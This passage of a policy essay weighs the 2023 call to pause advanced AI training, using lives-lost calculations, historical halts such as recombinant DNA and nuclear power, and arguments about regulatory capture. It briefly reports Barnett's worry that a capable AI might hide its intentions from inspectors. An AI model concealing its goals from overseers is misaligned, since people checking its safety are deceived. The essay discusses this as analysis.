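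The AEI essay conceded that many of the breakthroughs it described would take years to reach the public anyway. This weakens its case against a pause less than it might seem to. If a drug takes ten years to get from discovery to patients, and scientists need the next model to discover it, then discovering it six months late means patients get it six months late too. The delay disappears only if something else, such as a shortage of laboratories to test the drug, would have held it up for those months.

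The critics' best argument, which applies whatever AI is used for, is that each model helps people build the next, so delaying GPT-4's successor might delay every later model too. Mowshowitz replied that a GPT-5 trained six months late would be better by almost six months of progress, because the laboratories would have kept improving their data and methods. A formal model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) partly supports him. In it, computing power keeps growing while a laboratory waits, so the laboratory passes later milestones faster and falls behind by less than the length of the pause. If so, a six-month pause would delay the benefits by at most six months, unless it became permanent, as Pethokoukis feared.

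### Lives lost to delay and lives saved from extinction

To compare the cost of a pause with its purpose, both sides needed a common unit, and human lives will do for a rough sum. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths in the world at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Call it 60 million. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and that a pause delays the date when it starts to do so by the full six months. The people it would have saved in those first six months then die:

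60 million × ½ × ½ year = 15 million lives

Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Fifteen million is 0.19 percent of 8 billion, so the pause breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 0.19 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.81 percent. In general:

break-even cut in risk = deaths prevented per year × delay in years ÷ people whom extinction would kill or keep from being born

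The rows of the table differ first in the length of the delay and then in which people are counted. The last two rows use 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than today.

| Delay in the benefits | People who count | Lives lost to delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Alive now | 15 million | 0.19 |
| 3 months | Alive now | 7.5 million | 0.09 |
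| 1 month | Alive now | 2.5 million | 0.03 |
| 10 years | Alive now | 300 million | 3.75 |
| 6 months | Alive now or born in the next 1,000 years | 15 million | 0.014 |
| 6 months | Alive now or born in the next million years | 15 million | 0.000015 |

Fifteen million deaths would be terrible, comparable to the military and civilian deaths of the First World War, but that is small compared with the expected deaths from even a modest risk of extinction. Alexander put that risk at 33 percent, so he would only have to believe that the pause would remove about 1/175 of it to think the pause worthwhile. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent would need the pause to remove almost a fifth of it, which is a lot to expect from six months of meetings and testing. If the risk is below 0.19 percent, delaying the benefits by six months would lead to more expected deaths than even a perfect pause could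 prevent, counting only people now alive.

How useful those six months would be therefore matters as much as how large the danger is. If Castro was right that safety research can progress just as well without a pause, a pause would not reduce the risk, and any delay would be a loss with no benefit. FLI thought that laboratories were racing too fast to plan properly. If so, the same six months would be more useful during a pause than during the race.

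Some of the assumptions are generous to the critics. AI might never prevent half of all deaths, and if the chance that it will is 50 percent, the expected number of deaths from the delay is half as large. Counting lives also treats all deaths alike. If AI only gave old people another ten years, each prevented death would save ten years of life, whereas extinction would take about forty from the average person. The break-even cut would then fall from 0.19 points to about 0.05. But if AI stopped ageing, a person who died just before the cure would lose as much as anyone killed by an extinction, so the break-even cut would remain 0.19 points. That figure would double if AI prevented nearly all deaths instead of half.

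### When wealth is worth a risk of extinction

The best-known academic work on this trade-off is "Astronomical Waste", which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, published twenty years before the letter. He argued that every year of delay in settling the universe forgoes a vast number of possible happy lives. But he concluded that anyone who wants as many such lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one chance in two billion.

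The Stanford economist Charles Jones presented his own model in a lecture on 26 May 2023 (summarised in Markus' Academy, 2025). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He mentions a pause in research as one possibility but does not discuss FLI's proposal.

In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until

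value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. In the United States the left-hand side is about 6, which is the value of a year of life (roughly $250,000) divided by what the average person consumes in a year (about $40,000). As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10.

How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value to someone who already has plenty. Economists call this risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 1, Jones's society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If AI is twice as dangerous, with a yearly risk of 2 percent, society should not use it at all at either value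 of γ.

With γ at 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life, in units of happiness, is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year is worth 6 now, and even infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. People would be foolish to take a large risk of losing those 6 units to gain one more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a different model, similarly finds that when risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

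Longer lives change the result, because extra years do not lose their value in the same way. Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for 10 percent growth, with and without an improvement in health:

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI has no effect on death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
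| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, the faster growth Pethokoukis hoped for is a weak reason to risk extinction, but the better medicine he and Castro both hoped for is a strong one.

These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. A pause only postpones the gains, so a smaller reduction in risk can justify it. With γ at 2 and a small initial risk, Jones's equations imply that a six-month delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.33 percentage points when AI halves death rates, or about 0.10 points when AI only raises growth. The rough calculation gave 0.19 points. Jones noted that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but he did not model this. Houlden added this possibility to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), and in August 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases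 in which a pause was the best choice.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper replies to a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who dominated his 2003 argument, and considers only people now alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slow decline.

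He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

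Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay in this model is zero for an initial risk below about 19 percent, eight months for 20 percent, and more than five years for Alexander's 33 percent.

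This version of the model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its annual death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. The rate is too high because he assumes a constant chance of dying over everyone's remaining 40 years, although for most people that chance is low for decades and then high. With the real death rate, a short delay would be worthwhile at any initial risk above about 6 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent range that Alexander gave for the median AI researcher.

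Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full use. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised this advice as a pause "at the very end of the exponential". By this reasoning, March 2023 was far too early. Bostrom also warns that a premature pause may make people less willing to pause again.

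*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* supports pausing early rather than late. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds only 0.028 to a laboratory's total exposure to risk during the wait, because the early model is fairly safe. It then reduces later exposure by 0.201, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and moves through the dangerous stages faster. Pauses that begin after about the thirteenth month increase the risk. But the early pause helps only if moving faster does not make each step much more dangerous, and people who worry about a hardware overhang expect that it would.

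People also differ in how much they would lose by waiting. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and Jones likewise expects poor people to accept more risk in return for growth. Haggstrom, however, is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he called Bostrom's case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

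### What AI has delivered since

AI has contributed more to mathematics than most people expected in 2023. In February 2026, Clark reported that AI systems had produced proofs at the frontier of the subject.

Pethokoukis and Castro were hoping for something else. Cochrane remarked the same year that AI had not yet had a big effect on productivity statistics. Bostrom himself doubts that even systems close to superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. If a pause in 2023 had delayed everything by six months, the loss by December 2026 would therefore have been mostly scientific, and most of the 15 million deaths in the calculation would still lie in the future.

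A pause would also probably not have delayed each of these results by exactly six months. OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and the laboratories could have continued reinforcement learning on existing models. Some proofs might have come only weeks later, and others much later if the pause had frightened off the investors who paid for the chips.

The proofs make it easier to believe that AI will one day prevent millions of deaths, which raises the number of deaths to be expected from any delay. They are also evidence that AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Jones had expected the benefit and the danger to arrive together, since the kind of AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival.

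## Whether a pause would ever end

Every estimate of the losses from a pause depends on its length, and many critics expected the pause to last longer than six months. The Future of Life Institute gave them two reasons to think so. It asked for a halt of "at least" six months, with no maximum, and it wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable.

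### The standard of proof

A pause with an end date expires unless somebody acts to extend it, but a pause with a condition lasts until somebody meets the condition. FLI's letter mixed the two, and it could be read as setting three different conditions. The first, that laboratories agree on safety protocols, was achievable. The second, that those protocols make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", might never be met. The third, that someone be confident a new system's effects would be good, covered jobs, propaganda and democracy as well as safety.

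Criminal courts use reasonable doubt to protect the accused. FLI used it to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. In a footnote, it cited as legal precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That test is much easier to meet. For example, most people accept the risk of driving as reasonable, even though nobody could show that a car is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

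Bailey read the letter's sentence about confidence as a demand for nearly perfect foresight, which he thought nobody could ever meet. Bloomberg Opinion's editorial *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (6 April 2023) called FLI's approach "a formula for outright stagnation" because nobody can be "fully confident" that a technology "will only have positive effects". FLI had not asked for full confidence or for only positive effects, and a person can expect some harm from an invention while being confident that it will do more good than harm.

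The editors doubted that six months would slow AI much, and saw little harm in a brief pause that made people think about safety. But they worried that it would probably grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress". Thierer, on Technology Liberation Front, called the editors "100% right". Pethokoukis shared their worry, writing in Faster, Please! that the proposal's precautionary principle would "one day push for a permanent pause" while humanity was still well short of AGI.

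An industry can keep introducing products under a demanding standard. American law makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and regulators still approve about fifty a year. This is possible because companies may make a drug and test it on volunteers first. FLI applied its test before development, when there is no model whose effects anyone could measure. Laboratories might have avoided this problem by studying each model before training a slightly larger one, but FLI did not propose that.

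### What proof would be enough

In his column of 3 April, Cowen asked what proof anyone would have to give before AI progress could resume. He expected even a voluntary pause to draw attention from regulators and Congress from the first day, and perhaps investigations. Politicians would then polarise the issue, and the delay might go on indefinitely. He also warned that some of America's most innovative companies could lose talented staff, and that the delay would accomplish very little.

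His prediction that companies would lose talent depends on the rest of his forecast. Few engineers would quit over spending six months improving GPT-4 instead of training its successor, but many would leave if nobody could tell them when the pause would end.

In his post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen quoted an old Washington saying that "in politics there is nothing so permanent as the temporary". He thought few people opposed most of the measures on FLI's list, but he asked whether regulation had ever worked so well even in simpler fields, how long all this was supposed to take, and how the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis. He also doubted that laboratories could stop progress while continuing to improve their safety testing. If they learn to test models by building better ones, a pause delays the work needed to end it.

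A reader of Pethokoukis's newsletter pointed to the pause in student-loan repayments, an example both sides could use. In March 2020 Congress suspended payments on federal student loans for six months. Two administrations kept extending the suspension, and borrowers did not begin paying again until autumn 2023. But Congress did end it, in the law that settled the debt-ceiling crisis Cowen had been asking about. Millions of borrowers gained from every extension, while the cost was spread across all taxpayers. An AI pause would have had nearly the opposite politics, because a few rich companies would have lost money each month and had strong reason to lobby against renewal.

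Mowshowitz, on TheZvi, conceded much of the complaint about the standard of proof. He wrote that no new technology with wide social effects could ever meet it, and that anyone who wanted a complete halt should say so openly. He would have asked developers to wait until they were "certain that the new system can be contained" and that it posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before release. His version leaves out jobs and propaganda, but "certain" is stronger than FLI's "confident". Elsewhere in the post, he asked only for "highly robust checks" that a system was nowhere near the dangerous thresholds, without mathematical proof.

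He agreed that temporary government programmes often become permanent, but he did not think Cowen's saying about them applied to the pause, which was not a government programme. A promise among at most four laboratories has no agency to run it and no staff whose jobs depend on it, and any of the four can end it by starting a training run. If anything, such a pause is likely to end too early. This argument applies only to a voluntary pause.

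Mowshowitz also thought Cowen was asking too much of a two-page letter. He compared Cowen's demands to refusing a ceasefire until both sides had agreed on their future trade. He argued that if good rules take a long time to write, that is a reason to begin sooner. But the comparison leaves Cowen's question about proof open, because the two sides in a ceasefire usually know what would count as peace.

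Some people who welcomed a pause wanted it to last longer than six months. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, the columnist Peggy Noonan answered "No, Longer Is Needed" and wanted people to understand the dangers before the technology advanced any further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Hanson said that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety".

### Aaronson's questions

When the letter appeared, Scott Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. He did not find extreme caution absurd, and he wrote that some of his OpenAI colleagues had argued forcefully for slowing down. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories four questions that he wanted answered before he would join them, and he thought Yudkowsky's followers could answer all four.

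| Aaronson's question | The answer he gave for Yudkowsky's side |
|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet? | No, because AI could become to people what people are to orangutans |
| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short but better than nothing |
| When would anyone know that it was safe to resume? | When people understand AI well enough to explain mathematically why it will do nothing bad |
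| How can someone who ridiculed GPT as stupid now call it dangerous? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is frightening |

The third answer sets a clear condition, but nobody knew how to meet it. The answers also come from people who wanted an indefinite shutdown and so didn't mind if the pause never ended. Signatories who wanted a short pause needed a different answer. Aaronson was especially puzzled by those who thought GPT-4 unimpressive and dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse. To be consistent, he thought, they should also say that society should have paused the printing press to prevent Europe's religious wars.

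A colleague who had signed the letter gave Aaronson a more modest reason for the six months. Researchers had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, GPT-4 had made those papers obsolete within a few months, and the colleague wondered whether the same would happen with GPT-5. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough time to get papers into academic conferences, which Mowshowitz found too cynical. But the colleague had a point, because if studying a model takes longer than replacing it, safety research will always be about the previous model. A pause for this reason would also have a natural end, when researchers had finished studying GPT-4.

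Alexis Hunt, one of Aaronson's readers, wanted a pause to last until governments had rules for the dangers that people already knew about, and thought it incoherent to wait until nobody could be surprised. Hunt proposed 18 months, arguing that governments would miss a shorter deadline and have to extend it, "and once you extend it once, why not again? and again?" The computer scientist Henry Kautz replied that it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to end after six months or to cover only language models. He predicted years of lost funding for AI research in America and Europe.

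The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* favours tying each increase in scale to safety tests. One commenter sympathised with the wish for concrete criteria but thought it dangerous to demand them before researchers were ready. A bad test could do harm by giving false assurance, but Cowen and Aaronson objected to starting a pause before anyone could describe how it would end.

### Nuclear power

Hanson's example of a technology stopped by fear was nuclear power. Shortly before the letter, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that regulation had prevented most of its potential from being realised for seventy years. He said he had also seen progress on many other promising technologies "mostly stopped, not merely slowed", but he didn't name them. A reader on the blog quoted his similar remark that "They've typically just blocked change indefinitely" and asked which changes he meant.

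American utilities built more than a hundred reactors during those seventy years, and the number in operation roughly doubled between 1975 and 1990. But utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for three decades. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose and projects ran far over budget. Regulation caused part of the overrun because the rules kept changing during construction, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The first American reactors both started and finished this century, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

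Alexander overstated the case on Astral Codex Ten when he wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prevented anyone from building a plant between its creation in 1975 and 2023, and that America had had no major nuclear accident in that time. Dozens of plants opened in those years, and Three Mile Island was a major accident, although it released little radiation. He used the example to argue that regulation fails in a predictable way, usually preventing bad things but preventing good things too. He thought someone who feared that AI might destroy the world should perhaps accept losing the good things.

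The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefly stopped issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island, then resumed in 1980. The lasting damage to nuclear power came from high costs and from rules that grew stricter with no obvious limit. Hanson's example is therefore better evidence against FLI's standard of proof than against a six-month halt. The American outcome was not inevitable either, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, most of which date from the 1970s and 1980s.

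### Recombinant DNA

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) preferred the precedent set by biologists. Its staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the Asilomar rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, led to "huge progress in biotechnology". They added that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society, and so speed up later progress.

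The history largely supports them. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting the DNA of animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, roughly 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The American government adopted guidelines in 1976. By 1978, researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The government began to relax the guidelines within three years of adopting them, as experience suggested that the early fears had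 been too great.

Politicians did get involved, as Cowen would have predicted. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and then extended the halt. But a panel of residents recommended that the work go ahead under safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

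Several things helped the biologists stop and start again. The scientists who called the halt wanted to do the experiments themselves. They had stopped only a few kinds of work, so they kept learning from the rest. At Asilomar they discussed whether the precautions for each experiment matched its likely risk, and did not try to decide whether genetic engineering would be good for society. It also helped that the feared organisms never appeared. If a weakened bacterium had caused an outbreak in 1976, there would probably have been another halt, and it would have been justified.

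FLI's pause would have begun much like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, with a voluntary halt to one narrow kind of work, but it would have been harder to end. Many of the signatories had no large model waiting to be trained, so they had less reason to want work to resume. The biologists could also make their experiments safer by using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, whereas an AI laboratory can't weaken and contain GPT-5 until it has trained it.

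### How a temporary halt becomes indefinite

Matthew Barnett addressed this question in September 2023, in the AI pause debate that Alexander summarised on Astral Codex Ten. He was unsure about a brief pause but worried about open-ended restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, which he considered 10 to 50 percent likely. Governments could ban the technology openly, keep renewing a temporary halt, or write rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

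He thought the pause would naturally be renewed. A capable AI might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors, so nobody could prove a new system safe within six months, and perhaps not within decades. Fear of a hardware overhang would give governments another reason to wait. People who disliked AI for other reasons, such as the threat to their jobs, would also defend the ban.

Past halts have gone both ways:

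| Halt | Began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | 1974 | Scientists replaced it with graded rules in 1975 |
| American funding for some gain-of-function research | 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 and set up a review process |
| Nuclear tests by America, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
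| Germany's oldest reactors, after the Fukushima accident | 2011 | Parliament voted within months to close every reactor in the country |
| Cloning of human beings | 1990s | Many countries still forbid it |

Barnett counted the pause in nuclear testing as a temporary halt that became permanent, but it collapsed after three years, and governments had to negotiate the test ban treaty separately. His best example is nuclear power in Germany. The government announced a three-month halt, but the oldest reactors never restarted, and the country's last three closed on 15 April 2023. However, Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures when it announced the halt. A large movement also wanted to make the halt permanent, whereas AI faced no such movement in March 2023.

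Critics who suspected that "pause" meant "stop" could find support in FLI's own footnote, which gave human cloning and the modification of inheritable genes as examples of society having "hit pause". Neither pause has ended. However, a ban on human cloning is easier to sustain than a pause on AI would be, because no industry depended on cloning people, whereas some of the world's richest companies depend on AI.

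### The answers to Barnett

David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured regulation, came away from the debate mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed that it no longer served a purpose. American housing rules are a reason to doubt his view. Alexander observed that people a hundred years ago would have been surprised to learn that California had in effect managed to ban building houses.

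Other participants thought competition would force a pause to end. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose expected the decision to lift a pause to become a "culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research. She also expected progress in countries outside the pause to limit how long it could last, since political pressure to lift it would mount as they caught up. That would be a bad way for a pause to end. Cowen warned both that a slowdown would damage national security and that it might last indefinitely, but both could happen only if politicians ignored the security damage for years.

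Barnett answered arguments like this by saying that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because the computing power needed to train AI keeps getting cheaper. Belrose feared the same thing and thought permanent tyranny would itself be an existential risk. Alexander found the worry silly. He wrote that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or keep them, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. He also used a forecasting tool that put transformative AI at 2040, and could not push the date beyond 2070 even with drastic limits on computing power.

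But Alexander took the loss from a permanent ban very seriously. By then he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, down from 33 percent in March. He thought that without AI, humanity had more than a 50 percent chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses over long ones.

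Even a small chance of a long halt adds a lot to the expected cost of a short one. Suppose again that AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, and that a six-month pause has a probability q of lasting ten years instead:

expected delay = (1 − q) × ½ year + q × 10 years

If q is zero, the pause has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.19 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it. If q is 5 percent, the expected delay is almost a year and the required reduction rises to 0.37 points. It is 0.54 points at 10 percent and nearly 2 at 50 percent. The longer halt might also reduce the risk by more, if researchers used the years well.

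The relevant q is how much the pause would raise the chance of a long ban compared with no pause, and it could be negative. The harshest measures against nuclear power came after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, while the biologists at Asilomar wrote their rules before anything had gone wrong. Aaronson wrote that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. Voters would probably be less patient than he was. Someone who fears a permanent ban therefore has reason to fear a serious accident more than a six-month pause.

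### Later demands

FLI has since answered the question about proof, but its answer would not reassure its critics. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The ban has no end date. The second condition has little to do with safety, since the public could reject a system that every scientist trusted. Pethokoukis had predicted a push for a permanent halt, and this comes close, although FLI now wants to ban only superintelligence and not every model beyond GPT-4.

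Some supporters of a pause deny that it would mean stagnation. *Pausing AI is progress* presents a halt as time to build the technology properly, without the pressure of a race, and argues that avoiding a catastrophe is also progress. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every delay as a loss, but it does not specify when the laboratories may start again.

Cowen's political forecast came true even though the pause he expected to cause it never happened. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, which house the computers used for AI. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, objected that this would amount to pausing AI and would ration progress "through politics". Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, feared that such campaigns would probably fail and leave a much worse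 political climate for AI. By 2026 many people had reasons to oppose AI that no safety test could address, so a halt begun then would be harder to lift than the one FLI had asked for.

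## Who would gain power from a pause

Someone has to run a long pause and decide which laboratories may resume. Many critics expected the officials who did this, and the largest AI companies, to gain the most. Their reasoning comes from public choice, a branch of economics that treats politicians and regulators as people with their own interests.

### Baptists and bootleggers

A rule that costs each customer a few dollars may be worth hundreds of millions to one company, so the company hires lobbyists while the customers barely notice. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries therefore tend to get the regulation they want, which is known as regulatory capture. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere reformers help these industries. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked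 the laws because they closed legal sellers for a day.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied this "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the essay on its website. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. The argument has four steps:

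1. Sincere reformers win public support for new rules.
2. Large companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape those rules.
3. Obeying the rules costs a large company relatively little and a small one a great deal.
4. The reformers therefore end up with a cartel of government-approved companies, even if they were right about the danger.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 25 percent for a start-up with $20 million. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported on a podcast in which Andreessen said the big companies wanted a business that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

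Andreessen's main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another banking crisis. He wrote that the banks that had been "too big to fail" in 2008 were now much larger. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune 2025), an essay by a16z's head of government affairs, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the law passed. But the number of American banks had been falling since the mid-1980s, so Dodd-Frank cannot explain all of those closures. Almost no new banks opened after 2010, which is better evidence for Andreessen, although very low interest rates also discouraged people from starting them.

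### Whether the pause fits the model

The model fits FLI's longer programme better than it fits the pause. Auditing, certification and a dedicated regulator would all create costs that large companies bear more easily. The pause would have stopped only the leading labs and let the others catch up. OpenAI would have gained something, since nobody could have trained a better system than GPT-4 during those months. But a company looking for protection would have done better to ask for a rule that restricted newcomers.

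The leading AI companies didn't act like bootleggers in March 2023 either. Nobody from OpenAI signed the letter, and the heads of OpenAI and Google did not support it. Most of the AI executives who signed, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran smaller companies. Sam Altman better fit Andreessen's description in May, when he asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful models. Andreessen's essay appeared three weeks later and criticizes the drive for AI regulation in general. It links to a news report on FLI's letter in a passage about "extreme restrictions" ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes, neither of which FLI had asked for.

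In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. McCune counts it among the laws that would crush small developers, and says some versions would have affected research laboratories and hobbyists. Under Andreessen's model, the biggest companies would have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's more recent proposal to regulate models starting at 10^25 operations fits Andreessen's model better, since David Sacks objected that it would burden smaller developers. Large companies evidently don't all want the same rules, and whether a rule protects them depends on its threshold.

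### Musk's new company

Elon Musk was the signatory with the most obvious commercial interest. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes a Nevada filing dated 9 March 2023 that names him as X.AI's sole director. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later, and FLI's letter is dated 22 March. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* repeats a report that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter.

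Musk introduced the company, by then called xAI, in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. xAI said Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so a pause would have let Musk build it while stopping OpenAI from moving further ahead. This is the best evidence for suspecting his motives. It also undermines the claim that a pause would entrench the leaders, because the person with the most to gain was trying to catch up with them.

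When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. That report says he signed shortly before xAI was incorporated, but the company's Nevada filing predates the letter by 13 days. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt suggested more broadly that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so its verdict doesn't settle what he wanted in 2023.

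Musk feared AI long before he started his own AI company. He donated to FLI in 2015 and left OpenAI's board in 2018 after raising concerns about AI (Fortune, 2023). He may well have been both afraid of the technology and eager to beat OpenAI at it. In September 2026 he proposed that the leading American and Chinese developers examine each other's models before release, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). The plan would rely on self-interest, since rivals have good reason to look hard for faults in each other's models, but they also have reason to exaggerate them.

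### What a motive can show

Andreessen had a stake in the outcome too. He invests in AI start-ups and sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing its models for others to build on. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noted that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen earns. His interests conflicted, though. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that his firm, a16z, had bought shares in OpenAI, which would presumably have gained from a cartel. Among the other critics, Yann LeCun worked for Meta, and Andrew Ng ran an AI teaching company and an investment fund.

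Andreessen conceded that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives" and promised to consider the arguments on their merits. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that people who fear it make no testable predictions. But he also wrote that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and compared their movement to an apocalypse cult.

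If a financial interest discredits safety researchers, it also discredits investors, and nobody who knows much about AI would be left to listen to. A claim about what a model can do is true or false regardless of who makes it. Andreessen's point about goals, for example, can be judged on the facts. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably works towards checkmate and will sacrifice its queen to achieve it. People who fear AI are worried about that kind of goal-seeking in more capable systems.

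Motives matter when nobody can check a claim. In 2023 outsiders could not inspect the laboratories, so outsiders had reason to ask what a company stood to gain when its executive described an unreleased model as safe, or as dangerously powerful. Motives also help predict how lobbying will shape a law. Andreessen's argument was stronger on this point, since regulatory capture is common. But it concerns how to write the rules and is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

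### The laws the critics preferred

The critics were not proposing to leave AI entirely alone. In their AEI essay, Thierer, Orrell and Messerole listed laws that already applied to algorithms:

- civil-rights law, for example against software that discriminates between job applicants;
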